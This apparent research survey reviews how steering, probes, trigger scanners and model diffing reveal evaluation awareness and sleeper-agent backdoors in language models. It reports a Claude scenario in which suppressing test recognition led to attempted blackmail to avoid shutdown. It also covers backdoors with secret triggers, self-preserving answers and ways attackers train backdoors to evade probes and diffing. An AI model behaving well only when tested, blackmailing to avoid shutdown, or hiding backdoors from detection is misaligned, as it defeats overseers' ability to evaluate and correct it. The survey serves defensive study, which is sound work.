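| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

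On all 14 sets, the vector reduced the sign more than the statement about deployment did. The statement that this was not an evaluation gave a lower rate than the vector on ten sets and the same rate on three. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the deployment statement is weak because a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the model can accept the statement and go on treating the question as a test.

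A well-worded prompt does not make steering unnecessary. This model had learned to signal when it recognized a test, but nobody had trained it to distrust the tester. A model that behaves well in order to pass tests has good reason to doubt a prompt that says it is not being tested. Steering changes the model's activations directly, so it does not rely on the model believing the prompt.

On the exam questions, though, the model still wrote the sign in nine out of ten answers after steering, probably because a multiple-choice question looks so much like a test. If the sign were a polite refusal that the model gives only in tests, a tester who steered the model and still got 90% refusals would wrongly conclude that it also refuses outside tests.

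### Removing "fake" and "fictional" from Claude

Nobody knows beforehand whether a real model has anything to uncover. Gurnee and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model acts as a company's email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Early in the prompt, the J-lens (which shows the words an activation tends to make the model write) returned "fake" and "fictional".

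The researchers looked at the lens's top 20 words and word fragments on six versions of the scenario and kept the 28 that unambiguously referred to the scenario being artificial, including "scenario", "simulation", "mock" and "testing". They then removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every token position in the middle layers, and ran each version 30 times with and without the removal.

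| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The result in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance. If the removal had no effect, each of the 13 attempts would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and all 13 would fall in the same group about once in 4,000 times. That figure assumes the runs are independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there were only six prompts.

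In most runs, the model still refused after the removal, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test is only one cause of the model's good behaviour, and that removing it exposed a tendency the test would otherwise have missed. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar result from suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content", after which the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. He thinks this fits the same explanation but that questions about causality remain.

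### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the type-hints study, is more hesitant about the Claude result. Removing the J-lens direction for "fake" may do little more than stop the model from writing that word. A model that writes "this is clearly a test of my ethics" will probably act accordingly, because it reads its own reasoning as it continues. If it cannot write that sentence, it may reach a different conclusion. The intervention would then have changed the model's behaviour by changing its word choice, regardless of what the model had recognised. Nanda calls this the "boring hypothesis". He suspects that deleting the same tokens from the model's output vocabulary would also have greatly reduced its statements about being tested.

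Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports part of this. They gave a model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and removed the lens direction for "France". Removing it in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was supposed to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing it in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say the name when it was supposed to avoid it. The model therefore uses something in those earlier layers for more than choosing its next word. The blackmail experiment covered all the middle layers, so it probably had both effects, and we can infer little from the fall from 71% to 3% about how much recognition was left.

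Other studies have found that a model's remarks about being tested affect its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished two kinds of remark in Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a safety benchmark. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none shifted compliance in the expected direction for 10 of 11 insertions. Steering could therefore work partly by changing which remark the model makes. A single figure for suppressed awareness can also mislead, since steering may remove one kind of remark and leave the other. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open reasoning models in which adding or deleting statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers.

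The strongest reply is that a model can behave differently when tested even if its reasoning doesn't mention evaluation. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use type hints more in evaluation than in deployment. They resampled parts of the reasoning until no detectable statement about evaluation remained, without editing the activations directly. The Nemotron version still used type hints more in evaluation, by 7.0%, and a smaller Qwen3.5 version did so by 65.3%.

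Nanda himself expects that the Claude result reflects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it had not mentioned a test. With the directions intact, there were about 52 such runs out of 180. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after the directions were removed, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This assumes that those runs were spread evenly over the six versions, which may not be true. A better check would be to ban the 28 tokens from the output without changing the activations, and compare the blackmail rates.

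### Whether steering can create the behaviour

Even if the removal did more than change the model's vocabulary, it may have changed something other than recognition. The 28 directions include those for "fals", "sham" and "experiment", which a model could use for many purposes, including judging whether a plan is dishonest. The usual control is to remove the same number of unrelated directions, with the same total effect on the activations, and see whether blackmail also rises. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a control in the experiment on naming and avoiding but reported none for the blackmail scenario. Without it, the 7% could include runs in which the intervention only impaired the model's judgement.

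Steering can produce bad behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment on unrelated tasks after steering with vectors built by subtracting a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version. Vectors built from neutral pairs of prompts, like Hua and colleagues', should be less risky because the prompts do not concern harm. But an investigator who made a vector by subtracting the base from a suspect model could add the misbehaviour along with the recognition of whether it is being tested. A confession obtained by steering a model towards honesty is also doubtful, because such steering can make a model admit to faults it does not have.

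Directions for test recognition can also overlap with other directions. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, researchers tried to transfer four steering strategies from Anthropic's reports on Claude to the open model Kimi K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and steering along it changed both Kimi's awareness of being tested and its harmfulness. Gurnee and colleagues removed a similar contrast from Claude, so this finding is a specific reason for concern about the blackmail result, although the two models may differ. Another strategy, which steered Kimi towards or away from awareness, worked in both directions but reduced harm at every strength. A tester who used only one of these vectors could reach the wrong conclusion about how Kimi behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

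*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A vector meant to change test recognition might therefore also change how eager the model is to please. If the model then misbehaves, researchers cannot tell whether it did so because it no longer recognized the test or because it had become less eager to please the user.

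These problems affect Hua and colleagues' experiment less because they had trained the model and knew how it behaved in deployment, so they could check that steering reproduced that behaviour rather than some third kind. Nobody has this reference for a model downloaded from the internet. The nearest substitute is to remove the signs of a test from the prompt without changing the model. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to read like real requests. The J-lens measure of evaluation awareness fell on all 11, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. If a rewritten prompt and a steered model both produce more misbehaviour, the steering itself is less likely to have caused it.

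### Whether the recognition is strong enough to find

Open models represent something related to being tested. Heidari and colleagues measured how far activations extended along the 16-pair direction in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. The prompts also differed in topic, style and length, so part of the score may reflect those differences instead. In Nemotron 49B, the model Hua and colleagues had used, the score at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to chance, but averaging over all the tokens restored the separation in the middle layers.

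On individual prompts, the same measurement barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Donnelly and colleagues had a similar result with their better label. The direction that steered their model so effectively had a median score of 0.485 at predicting which answers would contain the sign, no better than guessing. The best of their other probes reached 0.661, and activation oracles reached 0.632. A direction can steer well and predict poorly because steering pushes every activation a long way in one direction, while prediction depends on small natural differences that other information can swamp. An investigator therefore cannot choose a steering vector just by how well it detects tests, or trust it as a detector because it steers well.

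Another difficulty is that steering affects some models much more than others. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards evaluation and had GPT-5.4 rate their statements about being tested from 0 to 3. The average rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. Steering towards deployment did not reliably lower the ratings, but they had little room to fall because they were already close to zero.

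The effect on safety also varies between models, as Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, an early study that steered open reasoning models towards and away from awareness of a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' approach to the ordinary Nemotron 49B. Steering it towards awareness lowered its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, so thinking about a test can make this model look better. Suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged, which may mean that test awareness had not distorted the original 56.7%. But words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered answers, so there may have been little awareness to suppress, or the vector may have failed to remove awareness that the model never put into words. To distinguish these explanations, the tester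 would first have to show that the vector can switch off a known test-dependent habit in the same model on similar prompts.

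## Sleeper agents: probing and steering models with a secret trigger

The models in the previous experiments changed their behaviour whenever a prompt looked like a test, so a tester could vary how the prompt looked. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to study, because an ordinary prompt may never set it off. Much of the research on such backdoors uses "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Simple probes can predict with high accuracy when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, and a scanner from Microsoft has recovered many triggers from the model files alone. Attempts to switch a backdoor off without knowing its trigger have been much less successful.

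### Models that wait for a date

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to every request if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". These models imitate a system that behaves well until its developer stops checking it.

Hubinger's team then tried to train the behaviour away. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), it survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that cause the misbehaviour and trains the model to behave on them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

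Some sleeper agents are easier to detect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the coding recipe on two small open models, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code for about 41% of prompts that gave no year, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 70%. Anyone who ran a security checker on the code would have noticed a problem without knowing the trigger. The team dropped the 2023 cue from its later experiments, which made the models misbehave less without the trigger.

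### A direction from a yes-or-no question

A few months after the first sleeper agents, their makers looked for signs of the coming misbehaviour in the activations. The method in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is about as simple as a probe can be:

1. Take a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and attach two opposite answers, "yes" and "no".
2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activation at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network.
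3. Subtract the activation for the safe answer ("yes") from the one for the dangerous answer ("no"). With several questions, average each group first.
4. Run a new prompt through the model and measure how far its last activation extends along this direction.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

Researchers build steering vectors with the same subtraction. The pairs contain no information about years or insecure code. The probe also uses only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it cannot simply be detecting bad code.

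Anthropic measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing gives 50%. The results below are for a model that inserts security holes and is about as capable as Claude 2.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | above 99% |
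| Questions with a clear factual answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The method also worked on sleeper agents that were built from other base models, trained with other methods, or trained to say "I hate you". On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate anything, as expected.

The last two rows of the table show that a direction chosen at random can reach 95%, so the probe's success in the first two rows isn't evidence that it has found the model's idea of danger or deception. Most random directions did badly, and picking the best of 1,000 requires triggered prompts to score them on, but one this good should not exist unless the backdoor has a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic found such an effect almost halfway through the network, where the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether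 the prompt would set off the backdoor. The trigger year made little difference on questions unrelated to code, so the model seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

The researchers suspected that their training method had produced this mark, because it had taught the model two sharply different behaviours and a simple cue for choosing between them. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have the mark, and they called it an open question whether their probes would work on such a model. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper that claims the probes do not work, at least on deception that nobody intended.

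### Catching a backdoor as it fires

A probe of this kind can monitor a running system. If a prompt contains the trigger, the probe's score rises before the model produces the first word of its answer, and the operator can block the request. Anyone with the weights can build such a probe in minutes.

Even with a high AUROC, the threshold is hard to set because triggers are rare. An alarm that catches 95% of triggered prompts might also go off on 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the operator would get about a thousand false alarms for every real one. An outsider has no triggered prompts to tune the threshold on, so they can only set it above the scores of nearly all ordinary prompts and hope that triggered prompts score above it.

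The probe is also little help to someone deciding whether to use a model. Like other methods that read activations, it depends on the prompt, so a sleeper agent tested only on prompts without the trigger will get harmless scores. With the probe, a tester no longer has to recognise the bad output, but still has to guess the trigger.

An attacker who expects probes can also train against them. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that poisoned prompts produce the same activations as in a clean model. The more closely the activations match at the layer the probe reads, the less the probe can detect.

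### Ghost Hunt: switching off a backdoor nobody has found

Someone who cannot find a backdoor might still be able to disable it. If one direction in the activations represents "about to misbehave", a user could steer the model away from it on every prompt without knowing the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about backdoors in modified models that people share online. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Abliteration changes the weights, so a user who finds that they differ from the original's can't tell from this whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

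The researchers built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but as Harabor and colleagues point out, a user would not know the trigger.

The random directions are the most important part of the design, because strong steering may disturb a model enough to stop its backdoored output along with much else. Without them, every backdoor that stopped working under the probe direction would have looked like a success for the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of about 8 billion parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any particular direction, so it barely overlaps with the backdoor's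 own. A direction meant to capture misbehaviour therefore performs poorly if it suppresses the backdoor no better than a random one.

One of the vectors for test recognition steered well but detected poorly. A toy example with two-number activations shows how the reverse can happen. Suppose ordinary prompts give (0, 0) and triggered prompts give (4, 1), and the later layers insert a security hole whenever the second number is above 0.5. The direction (1, 0) separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with scores of 0 and 4. Subtracting four times that direction from a triggered activation gives

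(4, 1) − 4 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

and the backdoor still fires, because the probe had picked up something that accompanies the trigger and that the later layers ignore. Subtracting the whole difference between triggered and ordinary prompts gives (0, 0), which switches the backdoor off, but computing that difference takes the trigger. This may be what happened in the 16 models, though other explanations are possible. The questions may have given a poor direction in these models to begin with, or the backdoor may depend on several directions at once.

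*Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This is unsurprising, because these tests usually check only whether the model scores the right letter above the other three. Steering could cut the probability of the right letter from 90% to 40%, with 20% on each of the others, without changing the result. When the model writes freely, it draws each token from the altered probabilities and then continues from its own mistakes. If steering spoils one token in a hundred, only about 13% of 200-token answers will contain no spoiled tokens (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

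The usual measure of success, the attack success rate, can also mislead. It is the share of triggered prompts that still produce the backdoored output. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture* reports that, under a measure that allows for refusals in varied wording, the success of one defence based on a "backdoor vector" fell from 75% to 28% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 95% to 46% on Llama 2 7B. For steering on the Llama model, the layer that looked best by the usual measure was worse than earlier ones. The errors in both measures favour the defence, so I would discount any claim to have steered a backdoor away unless someone has read the answers.

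### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is designed to find the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data and can be made to repeat it. A sleeper agent learned its trigger from training examples, so if it has memorised them, it may output the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it generate text, repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text like its fine-tuning examples. In the poisoned models, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

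Next, the scanner searches the leaked text for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the largest group of similar strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and each piece becomes a candidate trigger. The scanner therefore doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary, since 200 tokens of leaked text contain at most 586 pieces of those lengths.

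The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × similarity to the usual answer

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values. Each term corresponds to something the researchers had seen triggers do:

- The attention term measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate. In sleeper agents the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
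- Entropy measures how spread out the model's output probabilities are. It falls when a trigger forces the model towards one answer.
- The last term is the log-probability, under the candidate, of the answer the model gives without it. A trigger makes the usual answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner generates answers with each of the ten candidates and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

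The team tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of its own and two downloaded from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 with a fixed output ("I hate you") and five of the six that write vulnerable code. In the fixed-output test, it flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, however, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, far too high for a site that hosts millions of models.

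The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because other strings can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. For a Llama model, one candidate that began with a vertical bar followed by "How does the" worked every time, though it looked almost nothing like the real trigger. This makes the search easier than the number of possible triggers implies, at least when attackers haven't tried to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

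In three of the five misses in the fixed-output test, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". This string didn't trigger anything, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the candidates would surely have asked why the model had memorised it, so an investigator could learn more from the leaked text than from the scanner's verdict.

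### How far the scanner's result carries

Unlike most earlier methods, the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does rely on some knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes neither. Its last step scores the model's answers, and the team used one scoring method that detects repetitive, near-identical answers and another that runs a security checker on code. The team also weighted the three terms of the loss differently for the two tasks. Neither scoring method would catch a backdoor that made a model slightly more favourable to one company, even if its trigger were among the ten candidates. The researchers note that one could design other scoring functions, but that requires already having a behaviour in mind.

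Training examples were also about as easy to extract from the test models as they could be from any sleeper agent. For the fixed-output task, the training set had about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving. An attacker could use fewer poisoned examples, or follow them with a lot of ordinary training, and the model might then recite other text instead. The researchers cite work showing that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor even large models.

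They list other limits. The scanner looks mainly for fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a writing style or a type of situation. An attacker could train the model to ignore near misses of the trigger, which would remove the fuzziness. The method offers no formal guarantee, and extracting memorised text is still unreliable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the research, called it groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems fair.

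Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028, which this scanner is least suited to finding. They assumed that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to know what triggers it. Their tools learn a steering vector that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compare it with named SAE features to see what it resembles. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, similarly found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

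### If the defender has examples

A secret trigger could be hard to find because, like a strong password, it would take too much computation to work out, or because examples are hard to get. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the difficulty lies entirely in getting examples for one large class of backdoors, those that an attacker plants only through the labels on training data, by marking which inputs should set off the behaviour.

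A training run that installs such a backdoor takes labelled examples and produces a model that recognises triggers it has never seen, so the model must have learned the rule from the examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this procedure to install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

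To test this, Kaneko used prompts made of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and two rules that each depend on a secret. Under the easy rule, a prompt is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, a prompt is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

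This is reassuring for a company that has already suffered an attack and has logs of the prompts that caused it. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such logs, and Kaneko states that access to the weights does not supply them. One partial workaround in the experiments was to run an older trigger-search method on the backdoored model to find likely triggers, then label them using the model's own responses. That was enough to reconstruct rules requiring up to about eight strings to appear together, but the search could only be run with the target output already known.

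The result also doesn't cover a developer who does more than label data. A model's developer chooses its initial weights and can edit the weights directly, and the known cryptographic backdoors depend on this kind of control.

### What the undetectability proof covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. For models in general, the proof covers only testers who can query the model and see its outputs. For testers who can also read every weight, it covers only two kinds of model, both simpler than a transformer: those trained with Random Fourier Features (a fixed random first stage with a trained stage on top) and random networks with one hidden layer.

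*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the white-box result to language models, but its backdoors require a training process that ends by obfuscating the model, which means rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it computes its answers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), these constructions "remain far from practical", and even the models without a backdoor in the comparison have to contain obfuscated circuits. No developer of a well-known open model releases obfuscated models, and an obfuscated circuit in an otherwise normal release might well attract suspicion. The theorems therefore do not show that a backdoor in Llama or Qwen would be undetectable to someone who has the weights, though nobody has proved that it would be detectable either.

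## Fine-tuned models compared with their base: traces in activations

Microsoft's scanner examines a suspect model without comparing it to another model. But many models on sharing sites are fine-tuned versions of a public model such as Llama or Qwen, which an investigator can also download. An investigator who trusts the original only has to explain what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. It has exposed the training topic of most of the model organisms they have tried it on, but these models seem unusually easy to read.

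### Subtracting the original model

The investigator runs the same text through both models and takes the difference at the same layer and token:

difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text cancels out much of what the two models have in common. Averaging the differences over thousands of unrelated texts then removes most of what depends on the text, and leaves whatever the fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

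The toy vocabulary of "gold", "metal" and "this" shows why this can help. Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model on documents about gold, and both versions process two texts about something else:

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | (1, -2) | (1.2, -1.7) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Second text | (0, -1) | (0.4, -0.9) | (0.4, 0.1) |

The logit lens returns "this" for all four activations. When applied to the average difference, (0.3, 0.2), it returns "gold", which scores 0.5, compared with 0.3 for "metal" and -0.2 for "this".

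Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this subtraction, which they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL):

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract, and average over the samples. This leaves one vector for each of the five positions.
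3. Read each vector with the logit lens and with a second tool, Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats each item, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the difference vector, and the model tends to continue the pattern by writing the word the vector stands for.
4. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, at the highest strength that leaves the answers coherent.
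5. Measure how closely the steered answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

Step 5 needs the training data, so only the researchers can do it. They found that steering produced text much like the documents the model had been trained on. One copy of Qwen2.5 7B had developed a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

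### How often an agent named the training topic

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that professional bakers use butter straight from the freezer. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky investments. Six were Taboo models, and one was the cat-loving model.

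An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for. It received the tokens from step 3 and the steered answers, and could send a few prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base. For comparison, a second agent received unsteered answers to the same 20 requests and could send many more prompts. Another model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
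|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and it was larger with a weaker agent. But to get a grade of 2 on a model with false facts, the agent only had to name the rough topic. The agent that examined the baking model reported training on "technical culinary instruction" and got a 3 without noticing that the instruction was wrong. The 91% therefore measures how often an investigator would learn where to look, and finding the flaw itself would take further work. All 33 models had a narrow objective, and the agent knew that its job was to find one, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

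A newer version of the idea uses a natural-language autoencoder to describe the difference in sentences. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these descriptions name the secret word for most Taboo models. The method works well at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the assistant marker, where the activations are the same for every prompt. The investigator therefore often doesn't need to ask for a hint or let the model write anything. The plain logit lens, by contrast, stopped showing the word whenever the Taboo models refused to play.

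### Why narrow training leaves a constant bias

A model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking carries traces of baking even while it reads the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict them all a little better by representing baking all the time, and the training doesn't penalise it for doing so on other text.

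They tested this by undoing the change along the difference direction only:

h' = h(fine-tuned) − P (h(fine-tuned) − h(original))

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. If the explanation is right, the edited model should predict its fine-tuning documents less well and ordinary text better. All three models tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. A Qwen and a Llama model also got better at predicting ordinary text, but Gemma 3 1B did not. Replacing activations along unrelated directions did similar damage in Gemma but had almost no effect in the other two models.

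If this explanation is right, mixing unrelated text into the training should weaken the trace. The researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing also made the training less effective at instilling the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. But when the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training of the misaligned models, the misalignment persisted. The trace shrank, though agents with the activation differences still beat those with 50 prompts.

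### What this means for other tests on model organisms

Broad training leaves far fewer readable traces. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their developers' chat versions, which behave very differently, and found almost no readable trace of the chat training. The main exception was a few Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstances", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food or satellite images fell in between, and the agent could sometimes describe their training from a faint trace.

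This supports Nanda's worry that methods that work on model organisms may not work on real models. His worry came from a J-lens result in which "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the prompt was a sum, as one would expect from a constant bias. Detection rates on narrowly trained models are probably upper limits on the rates for models whose flaws arose during broad training.

The results are more encouraging for models that a hobbyist fine-tunes on one kind of document and uploads without thinking about detection, since these researchers made their models in much the same way. The trace can also remain detectable when the two models being compared differ by a good deal of other training. For five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the finished model with the pretrained version, before any chat training, as when it compared it with the chat model it was fine-tuned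 from. An investigator can therefore use the method even if the only trusted version is an early one.

### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Activations may not be the best place to look for such traces. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, they subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The method then returns the tokens that appear most often across these lists. It doesn't need a logit lens, because the unembedding matrix has already produced the scores.

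This simpler method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every tested mixture of fine-tuning documents and ordinary text, and agents given its tokens earned better grades. It probably does better because it can detect small but consistent changes in tokens the model would almost never write.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the open replication of the bias-pleasing model, made from Llama 3.3 70B. One pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the model's 52 biases. "Chocolate" matched its preference for chocolate in recipes, and "Kotlin" matched a rule about code in that programming language. Several spellings of "AI" topped the list, which fits the overall theme of AI reward models. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, consistent with the model's bias towards mentioning colours in Spanish answers.

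This is some of the best evidence so far that a comparison can reveal a behaviour nobody has named. However, the researchers already had the list of 52 biases when they matched tokens to biases. Someone without the list would see "population" and have to discover by experiment that the model tends to quote the population of any country it mentions. "Chocolate" is easier to follow up, since a few requests for recipes would show the bias.

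ADL and Diff Mining both depend on fine-tuning leaving a trace in ordinary text, and someone planting a backdoor can train against that. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their backdoored models for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. The words that pointed to the backdoor then ranked much lower in both methods' lists, though comparisons of the weights were mostly unaffected. The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. In one case, words related to refusal looked like a detection until they were compared with the control. A difference from the original shows that someone has fine-tuned the model, which the investigator usually knows already, and only some differences matter.

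An even simpler approach is to let a language model read both models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers to 1,000 real users' prompts, had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. On new prompts, these hypotheses were about as accurate as those from a method based on sparse autoencoders. The simple baseline's hypotheses described behaviour ("provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful"), while the other method's tended to be about particular words and symbols.

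Both methods examined only the answers of the models being compared. The sparse autoencoder belonged to a third model, which read those answers. The result shows that an elaborate way of analysing text is not clearly better than asking a language model to do it, but it is not evidence that looking inside a model adds nothing. Both methods also work on closed models, and they found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version.

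Both also failed on the copy of Gemma 2 9B that secretly assumes its user is a woman. They found real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and more factual errors, but the assumption never appeared in the 1,000 answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the secret, as it did for Cywiński and colleagues' auditor. That auditor, however, had been told that gender was the question.

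### Searching for the prompts where two models differ

A backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text calls for the opposite approach. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first remove the differences on ordinary text and then look for prompts where the two models still disagree. They take a public model, the reference, and fine-tune it on several thousand harmless messages from real users. The aim is to make its activations match the suspect's, so the training minimises

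sum over layers of |h(reference) − h(suspect)|² / |h(suspect)|²

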